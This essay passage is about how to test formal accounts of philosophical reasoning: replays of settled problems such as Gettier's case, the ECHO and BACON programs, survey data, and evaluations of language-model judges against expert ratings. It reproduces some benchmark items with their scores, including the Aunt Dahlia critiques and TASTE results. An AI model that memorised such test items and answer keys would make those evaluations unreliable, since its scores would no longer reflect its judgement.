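Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper is a good example. Many philosophers then thought that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier imagined a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers would say it isn't knowledge.

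To replay this episode, a tester would go through five steps:

1. Choose the problems by a rule fixed in advance, so that nobody can quietly leave out the ones the account gets wrong.
2. Reconstruct what people knew shortly before the answer appeared. For Gettier this means the literature up to 1962, including Bertrand Russell's 1948 example of a man who happens to look at a stopped clock at the moment when it shows the right time.
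3. Encode the material without the answer. Gettier's own cases have to go, and so does any vocabulary that philosophers invented because of them.
4. Run the account with its settings already fixed.
5. Compare the result with the later resolution, and with what a simple baseline would have said. It helps to compare the reasons too, since an account could reject the old definition for a silly reason.

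### How many problems has philosophy settled?

Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that few of philosophy's big questions have been settled, and that philosophers have converged on answers far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. He compares the 23 problems David Hilbert set out for mathematics in 1900 with those in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy*, published in 1912. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while none of Russell's has led to universal agreement.

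Surveys support him. In 2009, 931 philosophers answered 30 questions, and only one view got more than 80% support: that there is an external world and we aren't hopelessly in the dark about it. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60%. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a larger survey from 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed. These are some of the results:

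| Question | Most popular answer | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Yes, and scepticism is wrong | 79.5% |
| Can a contradiction be true? | No, that's impossible | 71.4% |
| Is there a god? | No | 66.9% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it's compatible with determinism | 59.2% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 51.9% |

Philosophers' opinions also change slowly, so a tester who wants more settled problems could wait a long time. On the survey's own measure, the largest shift between 2009 and 2020 in comparable departments was 7.5 points. Among people who answered both times, most shifts were under two points.

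General impressions of what is settled are also unreliable. Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views are in their profession. For example, Philosophy Talk's *Truth and Progress in Philosophy* describes physicalism as more or less settled, but only about half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured it. The same piece makes the better point that agreement indicates progress only if it came about in the right sort of way.

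Philosophers agree more on smaller questions. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, he got a respectable list, and Gettier's argument is among the examples he discusses. Most of the arguments on the list refute fairly specific views. Philosophers who lose an argument usually replace the refuted version of their view with a more sophisticated one, so the general view survives. A tester therefore has mostly these refuted versions to work with.

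Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, is more optimistic. He argues that philosophers have solved famous problems, and that we fail to notice because we don't look closely at how the problems were originally stated. David Hume's problem of induction is one of his examples. It consists of three claims that can't all be true:

- A belief about a matter of fact is reasonable only if it comes from perception or follows logically from beliefs that do.
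- Beliefs about the future do neither.
- Some beliefs about the future are reasonable, such as the belief that I will have dinner tonight.

Nearly all philosophers now reject the first claim, because evidence can make a belief reasonable without logically guaranteeing it. Stoljar says the same of René Descartes's argument that the mind isn't physical. Descartes assumed that matter is nothing but extension in space, which later scientists and philosophers stopped believing. Stoljar says that people who still argue about induction and consciousness are arguing about successor problems on the same topics, just as historians who have explained one war can then ask what caused the war before it.

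I think a tester can accept much of this without taking a side on whether philosophy as a whole makes progress.

Shan (2022), in *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing*, holds that philosophy has had many successes but doesn't need a concept of progress. A replay needs only the successes. Stoljar's examples are useful because he states them sharply. But in both, the claim that turned out to be false set a limit on what can be true or reasonable, so a baseline that always rejects such claims would get both right without any reasoning. Solving Descartes's problem also depended on a new view of matter. An account given only what people knew in 1641 could hardly be faulted for missing that view, so the replay would have to start later.

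### Three candidates

Gettier's refutation of the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief is less settled than its reputation as philosophy's standard example of a settled question suggests. In the 2020 survey, 23.6% of those who answered the question still accepted or leaned towards that analysis, 32.2% preferred a different one, and 30.6% thought that no analysis exists. Some of the 23.6% may mean something stronger by "justified" than Gettier did, so they needn't disagree with him about his counterexamples. Still, a tester who marks an account wrong for keeping the old definition is also marking nearly a quarter of the respondents wrong.

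Zeno's paradoxes are only partly settled. Suppose Achilles runs at 10 metres per second and chases a tortoise that moves at 1 metre per second and starts 90 metres ahead. He needs 9 seconds to reach the tortoise's starting point, 0.9 seconds to cover the distance it has moved since, then 0.09 seconds, and so on without end. Zeno concluded that Achilles never catches up. But the times add up to exactly 10 seconds, and mathematicians have had a rigorous theory of such sums since the nineteenth century. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone could complete infinitely many separate tasks. A fair replay would therefore test the account only on whether infinitely many stages must take infinitely long.

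The third candidate is less famous and probably the best of the three. In the 1960s and 1970s, some philosophers thought that the probability of "if A, then C" is just the probability of C given A. In 1976 David Lewis showed that this can't hold in general. Write A → C for the conditional, and suppose the thesis stays true whatever we learn. If we learn that C is true, the probability of C given A becomes 1, and if we learn that C is false, it becomes 0. So

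P(C | A) = P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C).

The thesis therefore implies that A never changes the probability of C. But the probability that a fair die lands on six is 1/6, and it rises to 1/3 given that the die lands on an even number. Anyone can check this argument, so the tester doesn't need a survey to confirm the answer. The drawback is that an account's success might reflect skill at algebra rather than philosophical reasoning.

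### Gettier's case in the RE model

The RE model is simple enough to try on Gettier's case by hand. The sentence pool has to contain three sentences: "Knowledge is justified true belief", "Smith has a justified true belief", and "Smith knows". The first two together imply the third. The agent starts by accepting the first two and denying the third, as a reader of Gettier's paper might. The weights are the same as in the jumper example: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

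Three theories tie for the best score, at 0.900. On one, the definition is false, on another, Smith doesn't have a justified true belief, and on the third, Smith knows after all. The agent has to pick one at random, so it has a one in three chance of agreeing with Gettier.

One might expect a second counterexample of the same kind to help. It does the opposite:

| | Best score with one counterexample | With two |
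|---|---|---|
| Theories that keep the definition | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| Theories that reject it | 0.900 | 0.813 |

The agent now always keeps the definition and revises its judgments about the cases. This is because a definition settles many cases at once, which the model rewards as systematicity, while rejecting a definition puts nothing in its place. If we change the weights to 0.6 for account and 0.3 for systematicity, the agent rejects the definition.

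This small replay doesn't refute the RE model, since Beisbart and colleagues don't claim that any particular weights are right. It does show that the result can depend on how many counterexamples the encoder happens to list. The encoder had to list at least one because the agent had no way to generate the case of Smith and his coins, and coming up with that case was Gettier's achievement.

### ECHO and the chemical revolution

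The most developed replays come from the history of science. The philosopher Paul Thagard built a program, ECHO, to choose between competing theories by how well they fit together with the evidence. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) applied it to Antoine Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against the older phlogiston theory, and to Charles Darwin's argument for evolution against creation.

ECHO represents each hypothesis and each piece of evidence as a unit in a network. A person tells the program which hypotheses explain what, and which statements contradict each other. The program then links the units, as Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, explains:

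- A hypothesis gets a positive link to whatever it explains, and to any other hypothesis that helps to explain it. The links are weaker if the explanation needs more hypotheses, which favours simple theories.
- Hypotheses that offer analogous explanations of analogous things also get positive links.
- Statements that contradict each other get a negative link. So do hypotheses that explain the same evidence separately, unless they are connected in some other way.
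- Each piece of evidence gets a positive link to a special unit whose activation is always 1, so observations have some credibility of their own.

Every other unit typically starts with an activation of 0. On each cycle, the program adds up the activations of a unit's neighbours, multiplied by the weights of the links, to get its net input. The unit's new activation is then

a(t + 1) = a(t)(1 − θ) + net × (1 − a(t)) if net is positive,

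a(t + 1) = a(t)(1 − θ) + net × (a(t) + 1) otherwise,

where θ is a rate of decay. Activations stay between −1 and 1. The program repeats this until they stop changing, and then accepts the hypotheses with positive activation and rejects those with negative activation. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative ones and 0.05 for decay.

Suppose hypothesis H1 explains two observations and its rival H2 explains only the first. With the default values on every link, both observations rise to 0.04 on the first cycle. On the second cycle, H1 rises to 0.0032 and H2 to 0.0016. As H1's lead grows, the negative link between the hypotheses pushes H2 down. The network settles with H1 at about 0.51 and H2 at −0.17, so ECHO accepts H1 and rejects H2. If the encoder decides that H2 explains the second observation too, both hypotheses settle at 0.34 and ECHO favors neither.

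In the oxygen replay, ECHO accepted Lavoisier's hypotheses and rejected the phlogiston ones. In the other replay, it favored Darwin's hypotheses. Both results are correct but unsurprising given the input. In Thagard's encoding, the oxygen theory explains seven of eight pieces of evidence and the phlogiston theory explains three, so a baseline that counted explanations would have reached the same verdict. The encoding also follows Lavoisier's own argument, which may understate the case for phlogiston.

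Mills and Gutierrez (2016), in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, object that a programmer chooses ECHO's settings, which look arbitrary. Thagard answers this fairly well. For most of the major examples, he did 1,000 runs with the settings varied between 0.01 and 0.1, and ECHO performed well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones. He then chose defaults that made the network settle quickly and used them for every example.

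Thagard can't answer in the same way for the encoding, because it differs in every example. His largest replay in the 1997 paper, Copernicus against Ptolemy, has 143 propositions and 214 pairs of competing hypotheses, and someone had to decide which propositions explain which. The more standard probabilistic approach would require even more from the encoder. Thagard calculated that a probabilistic version of the same network would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which only 469 could come directly from ECHO's links.

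### BACON and Kepler's third law

ECHO evaluates theories that people give it. BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed in the 1970s and 1980s, was meant to discover laws itself. Its best-known success was rediscovering Johannes Kepler's third law, which says that the cube of a planet's distance from the sun, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every planet.

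BACON looks for something constant with a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. Here is how that works for three invented planets with distance D and period P:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

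D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for all three planets.

### Did the encoder do the hard part?

In 1992 Robert French, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers, who later ran the surveys, made an influential objection to work of this kind. They pointed out that BACON received a short table containing only the two quantities that matter, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare, starting from a mass of observations and his ideas about musical harmony and perfect solids. They thought he would have needed hours instead of years if someone had given him the table and told him to look for a formula.

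A psychology experiment partly supports them. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that 14 people received the planetary data without being told what the numbers were. Four of them found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. The experiment was meant to support BACON, and in one way it does, because the participants searched for a formula using rules of thumb similar to the program's. But if more than a quarter of a small group can find the law from the table, most of Kepler's achievement must already be in the table.

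*Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen*, a Dutch article on the promises and disappointments of AI in scientific discovery, finds that BACON didn't use the data the discoverers had when it produced its versions of Kepler's law and the law of refraction, and that the discoverers didn't reach these laws by generalizing from tables of data. That counts against BACON as a description of how the discoverers reasoned, though the program could still be a good method.

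One reply is that nobody has to model everything at once. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had also criticized programs that find analogies, and Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and colleagues answered in 1998 that researchers can study how people compare two descriptions separately from how they produce them. That seems right, and ECHO could be a good account of weighing up theories even though people supply the theories. But if a person picks out the relevant considerations and the program only weighs them, a successful replay is evidence only about the weighing. Much of what Dai described as philosophical reasoning, such as noticing that a concept is missing something, would remain untested.

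### Testing theories of scientific method against history

Philosophers of science have used looser replays, without programs. In the 1970s Imre Lakatos proposed testing a theory of scientific method against the scientific elite's judgements about particular cases. If something that the best scientists regard as a great achievement breaks the theory's rules, that counts against the theory. He used this test against Karl Popper's view that scientists should give up a theory when observations contradict it. Astronomers knew for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, but they kept the theory, and hardly anyone thinks they should have given it up.

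Lakatos could do this because scientists agree far more about particular achievements than about method. It's doubtful that the same is true of philosophers. To copy him, a tester would need leading philosophers who mostly agree in their verdicts on individual arguments, and the surveys suggest that such agreement is uncommon except on small, mostly negative results.

Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan organized a more systematic attempt, published as *Scrutinizing Science* in 1988. Laudan and his collaborators had used a shared vocabulary to restate the claims that Lakatos, Thomas Kuhn and others made about scientific change, so that the claims could be compared. Historians and philosophers then checked selected claims against episodes such as the chemical revolution and the acceptance of plate tectonics. They found fairly good support for the claim that scientists will leave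 a difficulty unresolved for years before they abandon their basic assumptions, but poor support for the claim, central to Lakatos's view, that scientists judge those assumptions largely by their success in predicting new facts.

This is encouraging, since claims that had been popular for years could fail. But each study in the project depended on its author's reading of both the claim and the episode. Researchers also risk testing a claim on the episode that suggested it. Shan notes the same tension in newer digital studies of science, where people want to use the same data both to suggest hypotheses and to test them. So episodes that the designers of a formal account of philosophical reasoning had in mind while writing its rules shouldn't count as tests.

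### What a free choice of encoding does to the numbers

Suppose a tester replays ten problems, each with two possible verdicts, and the account gets at least eight right. If it were guessing, the chance of doing so would be

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055,

because there are 45 ways to get exactly eight right, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get all ten. That is reasonably good evidence that the account isn't guessing.

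Suppose the encoder may try several encodings of each problem and keep any that gives the right answer. With three independent tries, an account that is right half the time by chance fails on a problem only if all three give the wrong answer, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8.

| Encodings tried per problem | Chance of success on each problem | Chance of at least eight out of ten |
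|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.88 |

Even an honest encoder can bias the test. Someone who sees the account reject the oxygen theory will naturally look for a mistake in the encoding, and will often find one. They are much less likely to check an encoding that gave the expected result. Each new encoding is another chance to get that result. Encodings of the same problem resemble each other, so three attempts raise the chance less than three independent ones would, but there is no limit on the number of attempts.

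A simple remedy is to have three people encode each problem separately and to give the account a point only if it is right on at least two of the three encodings. An account that guesses then has a one-half chance on each problem again, so 0.055 is the right figure. Ideally, the encoders also wouldn't know the answer, which is easier to arrange for an obscure dispute than for Gettier, whom nearly every philosophy student has read.

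### History keeps the winners

The calculation assumes that a guesser would be right half the time, but a simple rule can do much better on a badly chosen set of problems. The theories of oxygen, evolution and the moving earth all replaced older ones, so "always side with the challenger" would get all three right. People remember these episodes and forget the many new theories that failed. Similarly, most settled results in philosophy are negative, so "always reject the thesis" would be hard to beat.

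A tester therefore needs some cases where the challenge failed, such as the challenge to Frank Jackson's argument against physicalism. In 1982 Jackson argued that someone could know all the physical facts and still not know certain facts about what people perceive and feel, so not all facts are physical. Some critics said that he had made a familiar logical mistake, like concluding that Lois Lane knows that Clark Kent can fly because she knows that Superman can. Philosophers of mind still disagree about whether Jackson's conclusion is true, but they now agree that he didn't make that mistake, so an account that implied he did would be wrong.

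Views that were once widely accepted and later dropped are also useful as controls. Early in the twentieth century, many English-speaking philosophers thought that we directly see sense data, private objects such as a brown patch, rather than tables and chairs themselves. Only 5% of those who answered the question in the 2020 survey favoured that theory. If an account applied to the literature of 1920 supports sense data as strongly as it supports the views that survived, that suggests its successes elsewhere come from matching what philosophers of the time believed.

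If the account favors sense data given only the arguments available in 1920, that alone shouldn't count as an error, because the best objections may not have existed yet. The tester can run the replay again with the later objections included. A good account should then assign less confidence to sense data, and the drop should be much smaller if the tester instead adds the same number of weak objections.

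Current opinion can also change. Between 2009 and 2020, the leading view in comparable departments switched on two of the 30 questions: whether aesthetic value is objective, and whether moral judgements necessarily motivate people. A tester who used the leading views of 2009 as an answer key would have had to reverse both answers in 2020. This is a good reason to prefer results like Lewis's, which have proofs anyone can follow.

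### Language models that have already read the answers

If the formal account uses a language model, or a language model does the encoding, the replay has another problem: a correct answer might come from the model's training data. That data probably includes Gettier's paper and thousands of discussions of it. Telling the model to pretend that the year is 1962, changing Smith's name, or replacing the coins with buttons doesn't remove what it learned.

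The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the answer appeared. A study in materials science shows that this can work. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple model, which represents each word by the words that typically surround it, on abstracts of papers published before various cut-off years. They then used it to find the materials most closely associated with turning heat into electricity, among those that no paper had yet connected with that use. The top 50 were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen unstudied materials to be studied for that purpose within the next five years. However, predicting what scientists will study is easier than working out why a material would be good.

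Researchers have begun to train full language models in the same way. Ranke-4B, a family of models announced in 2025 by a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, has versions whose training text stops at different dates between 1913 and 1946. Such models are small by current standards, partly because there is much less old text to learn from, so a model could fail simply because it is weak. A success also needs checking, because later knowledge can get into the training data. Old books often survive in later editions with modern introductions and notes, and the examples that teach a model to hold a conversation may come from a modern model trained on later text.

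Even correctly dated text may contain more of the answer than a tester expects. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell described a man who believes that the late prime minister's name began with a B. The belief is true because the late prime minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but the man holds it only because he thinks the late prime minister was Balfour. Russell said that this wouldn't count as knowledge. The training data for a model with a 1913 cutoff could therefore include something very close to Gettier's counterexample, which Gettier published fifty years later.

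## Comparing the account with experts' considered judgements

Philosophers have settled few problems, but they have opinions about nearly all the others, so one way to test a formal account is to check whether it agrees with those opinions. It makes sense to use their considered judgements, because first reactions, though quicker to collect, include misreadings and slips that an account shouldn't reproduce.

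### Answers, ratings and changes of mind

The simplest test is to compare the account's final answers, such as whether people have free will, with what most philosophers think, but this test is weak. Surveys of philosophers find that most leading views have only modest majorities, so an account could reject many of these views and still agree with a large share of philosophers. An account could also match every majority view without any reasoning if its answers were copied from the survey.

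Ratings of arguments are more informative. The tester uses the account to rate how much an objection weakens a position. Experts rate the same objection separately.

A tester could also compare how experts' views and the account's answers change in response to objections. Experts would write down their view before and after hearing an objection, and the tester would record the account's answer before and after adding the same objection to its input. This could distinguish two accounts that give the same final answers when one of them would give those answers regardless of the objections. The baseline should be an account that never changes its answer, because many objections don't change experts' views and such an account would match the experts in those cases.

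### Why arguments are easier to rate than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset on the idea that people can agree about arguments even when they disagree about conclusions. In one of their examples, Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and Bob raises two objections. He says that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. He also says that the theory breaks down if the universe contains infinite amounts of wellbeing, since saving a life then adds nothing to the total.

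It's hard to say whether utilitarianism is true, but much easier to assess the objections to it. The trolley objection is more central than the objection about infinity, and it depends on an intuition Alice might not share. The objection about infinity is harder to dispute, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice said at the start that she was only talking about finite cases. A utilitarian could accept all of this. Philosophy textbooks also mostly teach arguments, many of which both sides of a debate consider important.

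The distinction does not always hold. If a position depends on the claim that God exists and an objection simply denies that claim, rating the objection means taking a side on whether God exists. An account could also match experts' ratings of every argument and still combine the arguments into a silly conclusion. Ratings therefore test only one part of philosophical reasoning, though probably a large part.

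### A dataset of 951 rated critiques

Cooper and colleagues dated their paper September 2025 and posted it in July 2026. This version of the dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short position texts, on topics including ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The positions come from books, coursework, blogs and other sources, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. A rater typically spends 5–15 minutes on a short position and critique, and gives the critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

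- Centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the criticism.
- Single issue: whether it sticks to one point.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

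The overall score starts from strength multiplied by centrality. For example, a critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends has refuted a quarter of the position. Raters often disagree about whether a critique is a strong attack on something minor or a weak attack on something important, so the researchers compare only the product. An appeal to authority gets no credit for strength, so "Most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 as an objection to dualism.

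One of the positions claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which David Hume is famous for doubting that anyone could do:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can accept it while thinking that Bertie should stay single. According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2. If all her beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. This critique scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

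Claude Opus 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. This critique makes a good test item because it sounds so much like the good one. In both, the objection is that the argument relies on an unstated "ought", and a judge has to follow the logic to see which critique identifies it correctly.

### Scoring a judge against the raters

The obvious way to score a judge is to take the average squared difference between its ratings and the experts'. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models did better on this measure than a baseline that gave every critique the dataset's average overall score, a little over 0.3. Some of the models may have understood the arguments but given scores that were too high or too extreme.

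The researchers therefore also used a measure that depends only on how the judge ranks critiques of the same position. Suppose an expert gives critiques i and j overall ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, and rᵢ is higher. The judge's loss on this pair is

0 if the judge also rates i higher,

(rᵢ − rⱼ)/2 if the judge rates them equally,

rᵢ − rⱼ if the judge rates j higher.

They average the losses over all the pairs for each position, and then over positions. A judge who prefers the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument loses a full point by Emery Cooper's ratings. A judge who reverses two critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 loses only 0.02, which is sensible, since Cooper's own preference between them may be little more than noise.

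| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings should lose about half of the available points, so roughly 0.35 was available on average. GPT-5 lost about 23% of that.

Having models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering barely helped. The researchers compared ten pairs of similar models with and without this "thinking". The thinking version did better in six pairs and worse in three, mostly by small margins. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

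These are all models from 2025 or earlier. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, the score is now the correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The researchers estimate that even an excellent judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below that, but Cooper and colleagues loosely predicted that models would start to reach the limit in about a year. Their index combines this dataset with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of 91.

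An account can also score well on this dataset without evaluating the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that the critiques models wrote are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognizing the researchers' prose style. A tester should add a baseline that looks only at length and style, and credit an account only for how far it beats this baseline. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, but an account tuned on some of the ratings needs held-out cases even more than an untuned one.

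### What changed when the raters talked

Cooper and colleagues also tested their own raters. Four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated 43 and 23 of them. They worked separately at first, then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only for a reason, not just because the others disagreed.

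The researchers then measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average. In this measure, the difference in the overall score has half the weight, and the differences on the remaining scales share the rest, with the product of strength and centrality counting the most.

| | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
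| Raters after discussion | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

GPT-5 was further from the final average than any of the raters, but the comparison slightly favours the raters because their own scores are part of the average. If one of four raters gives a critique 0.9 and the other three give it 0.5, the average is 0.6, so that rater is only 0.3 from the average despite being 0.4 from everyone else. On the 23 critiques that everyone rated, GPT-5 was also barely further away than the most distant rater had been before the discussion.

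A fairer comparison uses Cooper's first ratings as the standard, because neither Caspar Oesterheld nor GPT-5 contributed to them. On the 209 critiques in the whole dataset that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld was still clearly closer to Cooper's first ratings, at a distance of 0.139 compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

Much of the improvement didn't require a discussion. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best language models' ratings while rechecking, but she felt they helped much less than looking again. A tester who doesn't have time for eight hours of meetings could at least ask each expert to rate everything twice.

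Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently, or from different views about how much detail a critique needs. The raters could often agree on the strength of a critique even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true, which is some of the best evidence for rating arguments instead of conclusions. By the end, only three critiques had ratings that differed by more than 0.3:

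- In one case, the raters read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- Another position held that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and said it was odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison.
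- The last position proposed that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique said that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would already have taken this into account.

The disagreement about the missing legs is the most worrying for philosophy because it arose from an intuition rather than a misreading. Thought experiments of this kind are common in ethics.

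The six raters were also a small, selected group, and four of them co-wrote the paper. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, most of which nobody else rated, so a high score on the full dataset mostly means agreement with one careful person. Her colleagues' agreement with her is reassuring, but they have similar interests, and a group of Thomists or Hegelians might well rate the same critiques differently. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

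### Agreement with people who weren't in the room

People who talk for eight hours will probably agree more by the end, whether or not they are closer to the truth. It would be more impressive if discussion also brought them closer to experts who weren't part of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether it did for research proposals in AI safety, which, like philosophical arguments, have no answer key.

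They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone. They then split into two pairs, talked through their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair:

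| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All preferences | 53% | 49% |
| Preferences held with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Chance would give about 50%, so overall, discussion did not bring people closer to those outside the conversation. It seems to have helped only when the researchers were confident afterwards, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons. The convergence Cooper and colleagues found may therefore be partly convergence on one group's habits. Philosophical critiques could also be easier to agree on than research proposals, and the two studies can't separate these explanations.

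Recordings of the conversations show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. Discussion can quickly correct a misreading, but people who understand each other can still weigh novelty differently.

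For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if a researcher held it with strong confidence after discussion and the two proposals were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

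With only 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of attempts, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from luck. The 77% is for cases filtered to keep those that experts found clearest. A tester who filters this way should report how many cases they discarded and how well people agreed on them.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals responded to different prompts, but on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they responded to the same prompt. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the prompt better, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the prompt improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. An account's judgements may differ from experts' because they are poor or because they answer a slightly different question, and it's worth ruling out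 the second explanation before concluding the first.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved in both formats Baig and colleagues tried, so the earlier finding that thinking barely helps may not hold for every newer model.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that the set-up let anyone form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, and then an hour to discuss them all. That is reasonable time for a first impression of a proposal, but most people would want longer before committing four months of work to it.

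Results can also look very different when there is something better than opinion to compare them with. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) tested whether models could choose good experiments on eight AI research problems, and scored them by how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. This doesn't contradict the *TASTE* results, because the model was newer and the task was different. But a model that fails to predict experts' preferences may still have good judgement, and philosophers rarely have an experiment that could show whether it does.

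### How well could a perfect account do?

Experts' ratings contain noise, because an expert may be tired or may read one critique more carefully than another. Even an account that was always right would therefore not agree with them perfectly, so a tester needs to know how high such an account could score.

Suppose an expert's rating is X = T + E, where T is the quality of the argument and E is random error unrelated to T. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from T:

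reliability = Var(T) / Var(X).

A perfect account gives every argument the rating T. Its correlation with the expert is

Cov(T, T + E) / (σ_T · σ_X) = Var(T) / (σ_T · σ_X) = σ_T / σ_X,

where σ is the standard deviation. This is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.6, even a perfect account correlates with the expert at only √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

Under the same assumptions, the judgements of two equally reliable experts correlate at 0.6. An account therefore does as well as another expert if it reaches 0.6, and is perfect if it reaches 0.77.

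In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with theirs at 0.59, which suggests that the model was about as good as one more expert at predicting what the experts had in common. The limit for a model is higher, at about √0.57 ≈ 0.75, so GPT-6 Astra could still have improved a lot.

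The same reasoning applies to choices between two options. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For this to equal the 77% in *TASTE*, p has to be about 0.87. A perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels if the labellers were as accurate as the checkers. The labellers were probably somewhat more accurate, because Baig and colleagues used only the labellers' most confident preferences.

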